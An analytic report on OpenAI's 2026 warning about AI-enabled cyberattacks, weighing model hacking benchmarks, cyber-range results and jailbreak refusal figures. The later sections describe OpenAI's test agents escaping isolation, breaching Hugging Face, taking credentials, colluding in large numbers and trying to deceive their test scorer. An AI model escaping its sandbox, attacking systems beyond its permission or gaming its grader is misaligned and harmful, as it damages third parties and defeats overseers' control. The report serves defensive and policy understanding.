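# OpenAI's September 2026 warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks will become far more widespread

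## What OpenAI warned of and how precise the warning was

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, warned that "AI-enabled cyber attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated". It expected this to happen in the coming months because AI models around the world were becoming more capable. A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems, usually to steal from or disrupt them. An AI-enabled attack uses an AI model for some or all of the work, from writing a script to running the whole intrusion.

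The warning is a single sentence in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), where the company committed $1 billion to help organizations that defend essential services on small budgets. Most of that help is subsidized access to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for giving verified defenders its models and tools for authorized security work. The forecast explains the urgency. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use AI to close gaps before attackers exploit them, which assumes that attackers will soon get better.

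The September warning repeats word for word a forecast that OpenAI had published a week earlier, on 27 August, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 corporate signatories. The repetition is therefore not additional evidence for the forecast.

Neither document gives a number of attacks, a probability or an end date, and neither defines "AI-enabled", "widespread" or "sophisticated". The only actual attacks OpenAI mentions in the September announcement are the recent ones on American water systems, which it brings up to describe the help it offered afterwards. It does not say there that the attackers used AI, although a news report a week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), mentioned a script that was apparently AI-generated. The only length of time given is six months, the period in which OpenAI wants defenders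 to use up the subsidy.

OpenAI wrote that AI-enabled cyberattacks "will" become far more widespread, without a "may" or a "could", and it backed the claim with a billion dollars. That makes it worth working out what would have to happen for the claim to be right, even though an open letter doesn't need the precision of a scientific forecast.

### Some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. Definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, also cover weak procedures and internal controls. A pump controller that anyone on the internet can reach without a password has a vulnerability, even if its software works as the maker intended. Much of what worried the August letter's signatories was similarly mundane. OpenAI listed excessive permissions, misconfigurations, weak authentication and old, unpatched systems.

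An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet. NIST's *zero day attack* covers flaws in hardware and in firmware, the low-level software built into devices, as well as in ordinary programs. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains that security people call a zero-day an "n-day" once it becomes public. An n-day can do just as much damage to an organization that has not yet installed the fix. AI could therefore help attackers by finding unknown flaws or by turning published flaws into working exploits before defenders patch them.

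A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers usually run these models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut users off. They lack this control over an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that downstream users can modify such models without restriction. It also defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt during a multi-step task and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. An attacker could therefore give an agent a whole task instead of only asking a model for a script.

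A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker who gains control of one can affect the physical plant as well as its data.

### From December 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI's warning followed nine months of similar statements, from the company and from governments.

- **10 December 2025.** In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach a "High" level of hacking capability.
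- **29 April 2026.** Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported on OpenAI's case for wider access to advanced AI for defenders, in tiers that depend partly on the user's identity.
- **May 2026.** OpenAI unveiled Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*.
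- **22 June 2026.** The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).
- **July 2026.** OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code, as reported by Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*.
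- **10 August 2026.** OpenAI brought more security companies into Daybreak with OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In the same month it split the program into two tiers, one for common defensive work and one for more sensitive work.
- **27 August 2026.** OpenAI published the open letter.
- **3 September 2026.** OpenAI repeated the forecast and launched the $1 billion program.

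### Four claims in one sentence

The forecast makes claims about timing, spread, sophistication and cause. Some of these can be true while others are false, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The timing is the least precise part of OpenAI's warning. "The coming months" has no end date, so the deadline moves each time someone repeats the phrase. The Five Eyes agencies were similarly vague in June when they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took this to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted frontier models would be broadly available within the year. That forecast is about access, and attacks would presumably follow after a lag that nobody has specified. Axios read the August letter as giving organizations only months to prepare, which is a different claim again.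 Anyone who wants to score OpenAI's forecast has to choose a date. Early March 2027, when the six months of the spending plan would end, is a defensible choice, though OpenAI never tied the forecast to the plan. A more generous reader might allow a year.

The best available standard for what "sophisticated" should mean is still the definition of "High" capability in OpenAI's December 2025 post. A model meets it if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI published test scores alongside the definition. In September it did not use the definition to predict what attackers would do by a certain date, perhaps because a developer can measure a model in its own laboratory but knows much less about what attackers do with everybody's models.

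OpenAI warned that attacks would become both more widespread and more sophisticated, but either could happen without the other. If AI lets thousands of beginners run crude attacks that used to require some skill, attacks will become more widespread, but the average attack may well become less sophisticated. Attacks could also become more sophisticated without becoming more widespread, if two or three governments use agents to carry out intrusions of a quality never seen before and everyone else carries on as they were.

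OpenAI's forecast also names a cause. It expects the change *as* models around the world improve, so a surge in attacks caused by a war or a new criminal market in stolen passwords would not bear it out. "Around the world" includes models from other developers. On launch day, Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reported that OpenAI and its peers largely restrict the hacking abilities of their strongest models, and that fast progress in open-weight models is why people fear attacks will come sooner than they had expected. If this is the mechanism, OpenAI could run its own models flawlessly and the forecast would still come true.

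### What "widespread" could mean

The claim about spread is the least precise. "Far more widespread" could refer to the number of AI-enabled attacks, their share of all attacks, the number of attackers able to carry them out, or the harm they do.

Journalists interpreted the warning differently. The Fox Business headline, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (Cirrone, 2026), emphasized the number of attacks. Axios wrote of a "swarm" of threats and attributed it to sophisticated capabilities becoming cheaper and more accessible, which emphasizes how many people can attack. Infosecurity Magazine emphasized harm, describing attacks escalating until they endanger critical public services.

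A risk model from before the warning helps to separate these. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from a type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. In the simplest case the factors multiply:

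expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The number of attacks is the product of the first two factors. The formula doesn't include the share of attacks that are AI-enabled, so that share can change without affecting harm.

The following table shows how this could play out. **All its numbers are invented.** In the first year, 200 criminal groups make 50 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000, so victims lose $200 million in total.

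| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2, case A | Year 2, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to mount an AI-enabled attack | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI-enabled attacks | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-enabled share | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Success rate of AI-enabled attacks | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Success rate of other attacks | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm from AI-enabled attacks | $20 million | $60 million | $60 million |
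| Harm from all attacks | $200 million | $200 million | $240 million |

In case A, groups that used to write their fraudulent emails and scripts by hand let a model write them. The AI-enabled share triples, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI-enabled attacks had tripled, but total attacks and total harm stay the same. In case B, the number and share of AI-enabled attacks don't change, but the models become better at the job and total harm rises by a fifth. The harm from AI-enabled attacks is $60 million in both cases, so a reader could not tell them apart from a statistic on AI-enabled attacks alone.

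The number of capable attackers stays constant in the table, but it could jump the day somebody releases a strong open-weight model, before any attack occurs. In practice, all the quantities would probably move together to some degree. Murray and colleagues modeled nine types of attack, and their results suggest that AI raises each of the four factors in at least one scenario and that no single factor is key. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

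The most natural reading of OpenAI's sentence is probably that it refers to the number of attacks. But the case for spending $1 billion rests on the harm attacks cause, above all to organizations that cannot defend themselves.

Data on any of this are poor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents conflates how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often use leads to harm. They tried to establish a trend in data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The telecoms company Verizon, which compiles breach reports from many contributors, recorded 927 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance in the first period and 1,300 in the second. Among those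 it could attribute to large firms, the number fell from 117 to 50, which Mengesha and colleagues put down mostly to noise and to changes in who contributed data. In most cases Verizon did not know the size of the firm, and no source sorted breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. Mengesha and colleagues thought it likely that attacks and the use of AI in them had both increased, but they could not quantify either and declined to classify the trend.

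Their definition of "AI-enabled" covers any use of AI by an attacker, and on that basis they assume that AI is already involved in practically all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector. If that is right, the share of these attacks that use AI cannot become far larger, so OpenAI's forecast could be impossible to meet in that sector. The forecast could easily be met under a stricter definition, such as attacks in which an agent carries out most of the steps, because that share has much more room to grow.

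Fraud statistics show how wide the range can get. Investment fraud is a related case rather than a direct example, since it mostly involves persuading people, not breaking into computers. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues note that about 4,400 of them, or 6%, mentioned AI. But about 85% of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated images and voices. The AI-enabled share could be almost anywhere between 6% and 85%, depending on how many of those scammers used such material, and victims often can't tell whether they did.

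Another weakness of news-based databases is that they can include warnings alongside attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the August letter, OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), is classified as a hazard because the letter describes plausible future harm. The entry's AI-generated summary puts the forecast in the present tense, describing attacks as "becoming more frequent and sophisticated". The letter therefore adds one to a raw count of the monitor's entries on AI and cyberattacks, even though the entry doesn't record an attack.

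Better figures may exist that are not public. Financial firms report breaches directly to government authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that those authorities may hold enough data to establish a trend.

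## The December 2025 warning and tests of models' hacking skill

OpenAI's warning of 10 December 2025 included figures, unlike its September 2026 forecast. OpenAI reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected upcoming models to continue that trend and said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability.

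High is the lower of two thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI says a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. The company commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

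For hacking, the December post set the threshold at remote zero-day exploits (ones that work over a network) against well-defended systems, or real help with complex intrusions. The framework's own wording, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, covers models that help scale up attacks by automating them from end to end, or that automate the discovery and exploitation of significant vulnerabilities. A model that ran thousands of ordinary intrusions unsupervised could arguably meet that wording without beating a well-defended system. The framework's wording is closer to "widespread" in the September forecast, while the December post's is closer to "sophisticated".

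### What a capture-the-flag exercise measures

The organizers of a capture-the-flag exercise hide a "flag", usually a short string of characters, where a player can reach it only by breaking in. The player, human or machine, has to find a weakness in the target, exploit it and submit the flag. The format suits AI testing because a computer can score it.

These exercises leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The player knows that there is something to find, no security team is watching, and a clumsy attempt that would set off alarms in a company has no consequences. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking skill since 2023, also notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level exercises test particular skills in isolation. A real attack strings together dozens of steps across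 several machines and parts of a network, which takes human experts many hours, days or weeks, and they have to find their way around a network they have never seen.

In its December post, OpenAI doesn't say how many exercises it used or how well a human professional would do on them. The model's score of 76% doesn't show how it compares with human hackers or how often its attacks on real companies would succeed. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) linked the rise to models working on their own for longer, which makes practical brute-force attacks in which the model keeps trying things until something works. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a digest of the same story, includes the caveat that "in any defended environment" such an attack "would be caught pretty easily".

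AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts. By September OpenAI had retired the exercises behind its December figures because they had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI explained this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest model at the time.

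### Did the forecast come true?

On 23 January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company would reach the High level "soon", according to the security site HackerNoob.tips (2026). In February OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day it launched the $1 billion program and repeated its forecast.

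A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems in real use. ("Hardened" means that the owner has deliberately made the system difficult to attack.) It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A High model, by contrast, may only be able to assist a human attacker.

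The December forecast was therefore right and, if anything, too cautious. But a model "treated as High" has not necessarily been shown to be High, since a company that is unsure can apply the label as a precaution. OpenAI also wrote the scale, ran many of the tests and awarded the rating. A high rating advertises how powerful the product is but also obliges OpenAI to restrict it, so the company has incentives to rate it both higher and lower. Tests by outsiders are therefore a useful check.

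### Simulated networks and human hours

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry an attack through to the end, to make its tests more like real intrusions. In one range, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around a corporate network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. It capped each model's work at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

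Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this failure may not mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range.

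AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The general version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. OpenAI released a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that spring in a limited preview for security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

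In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI also compares models with people by estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over the nine months between OpenAI's December and September warnings, the slower rate would roughly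 double the horizon and the faster one would nearly quadruple it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

A second study, by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research working with ten professional security experts, also found that models' hacking skill is growing, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours.

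The hour figures themselves are less reliable. AISI's estimates for the strongest models depend on six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also shows the leading time horizon rising from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget per task goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, so tests with a small budget understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May. Cheating can make models look stronger than they are, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

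### Turning known flaws into exploits

The ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, the one difficult step that n-day attacks depend on.

The benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a flag. A second AI agent checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. Academics designed the benchmark, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments. In the main test,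 the researchers switched off the models' safety filters and the targets' standard defenses.

| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw (of 898) | Successes left with standard defenses on | Flags retrieved by any route | Average time per success | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 | 55 minutes | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 | 50 minutes | about $260 |
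| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 | 51 minutes | about $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 | 18 minutes | about $1,300 |

The cost column shows each model's estimated bill for the whole benchmark, including failed runs, divided by its number of exploits. Successful runs alone cost much less, about $23 each for GPT-5.5, but an attacker would have to pay for the failed runs too.

Most of the exploits failed against standard defenses, such as shuffling where a program keeps things in memory so that an attacker can't predict the location. When the researchers turned these defenses on and repeated the tasks each model had completed, Mythos Preview failed 71% of them and GPT-5.5 failed 82%. An attacker would face these defenses in up-to-date software, so the second column of figures is a better guide to the danger than the first. Still, 45 exploits got past defenses that took decades to develop.

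The total number of flags retrieved by any route may matter more to a victim than the official score. GPT-5.5 reached the flag 90 times through a flaw other than the one it was given. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted a controlled comparison, but a criminal could use any flaw that worked. In some of the 90 cases, the model may have remembered the flaw, since models can know about old flaws in old software.

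The two-hour limit also leaves some ability unmeasured. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. There is no human score for comparison, and 898 is not a realistic maximum because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

ExploitGym later became known for another reason: OpenAI's models were working on it when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

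### How well the tests support the Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. Some of that large increase is surely real, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a revised version with 869 tasks and limited only the tokens, not the time.

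Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's recall of the older flaws probably explains part of the drop, although the newer flaws may also be harder. During the new test, the model also found and used two zero-days that it had not been asked to find.

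The tests most relevant to the Critical threshold were longer. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working exploit chain, but for a build that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a second test, it found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain greater privileges on the machine, within 12 hours. OpenAI does not say what these runs cost or how long a human team would have taken.

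OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven "Elite" ones. The labels are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third of what it had cost with Sol. On a set of smaller challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion, the skill an intruder most needs if people are watching the network.

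Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This fits poorly with a threshold that requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes evidence of such exploits in detail for only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results don't contradict OpenAI's, since the set-ups differed and "hardened" can mean many things. But on the first of the two conditions, the Critical rating seems to depend on a generous reading of "many".

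Support for the second condition, an attack from start to finish, came three months later, on 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from a new range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no intentionally planted way in. This made it much harder to attack than the older ranges, where the builders had arranged vulnerabilities into a route.

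GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped the twelfth attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", as quoted in Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

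The model that OpenAI rated High failed completely and the one it rated Critical almost always succeeded, so the two levels seem to reflect a real difference in skill. On the day OpenAI repeated its forecast, it was releasing a model that could take over a carefully designed network, at least with the safeguards off. Thesis9 lists two other important caveats: no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The December 2025 remark that a defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily" may be out of date, but Zero Energy didn't test it.

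### From "a model can" to "attackers will"

Of the four factors in the formula from Murray and colleagues, the tests mostly measure something close to the chance of success, and only for a model without safeguards attacking a target without defenders. They give some indication of what an attempt costs, but almost none of how many people want to make one.

An attacker first needs access to a model with these skills. The Zero Energy and ExploitGym scores come from versions with safeguards disabled, which the developers provide to approved testers. Android Central reported that the public version of Astra blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to verified defenders through Daybreak. To use the capabilities AISI tested, a criminal has to get around the safeguards, steal the model, obtain approved access by fraud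 or wait for an open-weight model of similar skill. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier.

When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. But the researchers used their ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try to disguise the request. OpenAI tests for that with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of them in the cyber tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the released product has further filters around the model. However, AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated way to generate jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. So the safeguards probably stop casual misuse but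 are less effective against a skilled group that needs to get through only occasionally.

Computing costs look like a minor obstacle. If only one run in a hundred succeeded against real companies and their defenders (a rate invented for illustration), each success would cost about $5,000 at $50 a run, which is little compared with what a serious intrusion can earn. This is the best argument from the tests for expecting more attacks as well as better ones, because attackers can afford to try many targets. But criminals also have to turn access into money and avoid arrest, and a model that finds browser flaws doesn't obviously help with either.

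The tests are least useful for judging attackers' motives. Someone who makes a good living from stolen passwords may have no use for a zero-day, and a government that could use one may prefer to keep it for years. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected disaster within weeks, but it is a weak argument against OpenAI's forecast, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had filters and attacks could become far more common without causing a catastrophe.

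## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models

Laboratory tests had not shown how well a model would do against a real company with its own security staff. OpenAI got part of an answer by accident in July 2026, when models it was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. No criminal was involved, but on 26 August, the day before the open letter, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and used it to predict what attackers would soon do.

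### What the agents reached

The agents got onto the open internet on 8 July. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and remained active there until Monday 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the models carried out the attack in hours and a human hacker would have needed weeks. This is plausible, but about 700 agents took part, many of them at the same time, so a large human team would be a fairer comparison than one hacker. Still, an attacker who can pay for the computing gets a team of that size without recruiting anyone, which may matter more than the speed.

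In total, the agents ran code on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. Some of the data came from a user's account, which held files for a different AI hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

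The damage was small compared with what such access would have allowed. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and said it had checked that the software it publishes was clean. Many developers download and run this material, so a malicious intruder could have used it to reach other victims. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never got into a released product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

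### How Hugging Face caught them

Hugging Face detected the intrusion using language models that sift its security alerts. The company fixed the flaws, removed the intruding agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

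For this analysis, Hugging Face first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Their safety filters blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program. The episode is a good argument for verifying defenders before an emergency, as Daybreak tries to do, and it shows that open-weight models can help defenders.

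When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation that uncovered the Hugging Face breach a day later. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

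The case only partly supports the December 2025 remark that a defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". Hugging Face caught this one within days, but the agents had already spent a weekend in its systems. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal in this case did not reach anyone that quickly.

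OpenAI did worse. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to the same series of tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system, took it offline and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI found that the agents had tried to deceive the test's automated scorer, but saw little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. An intruder that tried harder to hide from people might have gone undetected for longer at either company.

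### From an accident to a forecast

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the breach to explain why AI-enabled attacks may spread. It says that the company's own models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are missing, and that many models from outside OpenAI, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. It adds that other people may then deliberately use such models for attacks that are faster, larger and better coordinated than human ones.

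OpenAI goes further in its technical report of the same day, where it expects attackers to adopt "agent collectives", groups of agents that share discoveries and divide up the work. In the heading of that passage, OpenAI writes that attackers "may" do this, but a few paragraphs later it writes that they "will", and that their attacks will be more sophisticated than the July breach. It gives no evidence about actual attackers in between, and bases the stronger wording on rapid progress in AI.

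The breach is strong evidence for the first step but no evidence about the second, which depends on how fast other developers catch up. It provides little evidence about the third, which depends on what criminals and governments decide to do, because it was an accident that involved neither. The breach also differed from a criminal attack in several ways, and those differences have mixed implications.

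An internal prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, carried out most of the breach. No outsider could have used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated a break-in on another server but failed to extend its access, and others copied small amounts of private data. Sol's results are probably a better guide to what an outsider could have done in July, although its agents benefited from the prototype's discoveries.

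The models also ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. This is reassuring about accidents but less so about crime, because a criminal would choose his own instructions and could run an open-source model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Axios that removing the guardrails from such a model was "trivial".

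OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and the agents with larger budgets were more likely to join in. Few criminals could pay for that much computing, but they might not need to, because the agents spent most of their effort on something no criminal would care about.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior, and they counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. Forlini reported that the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their test within hours of making contact. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they hoped to get past. Someone who only wanted Hugging Face's data could presumably have taken it with much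 less computing.

The agents also had no one directing them. They got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. A human organizer could have prevented much of this wasted effort, so the breach may understate what the same models would do for a criminal. However, the agents did not have to make money from the break-in or avoid arrest, as a criminal would.

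### Was it a failure of isolation?

Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software security company Semgrep, blamed people. "The AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails," he argued, as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. Plenty of evidence supports this view. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

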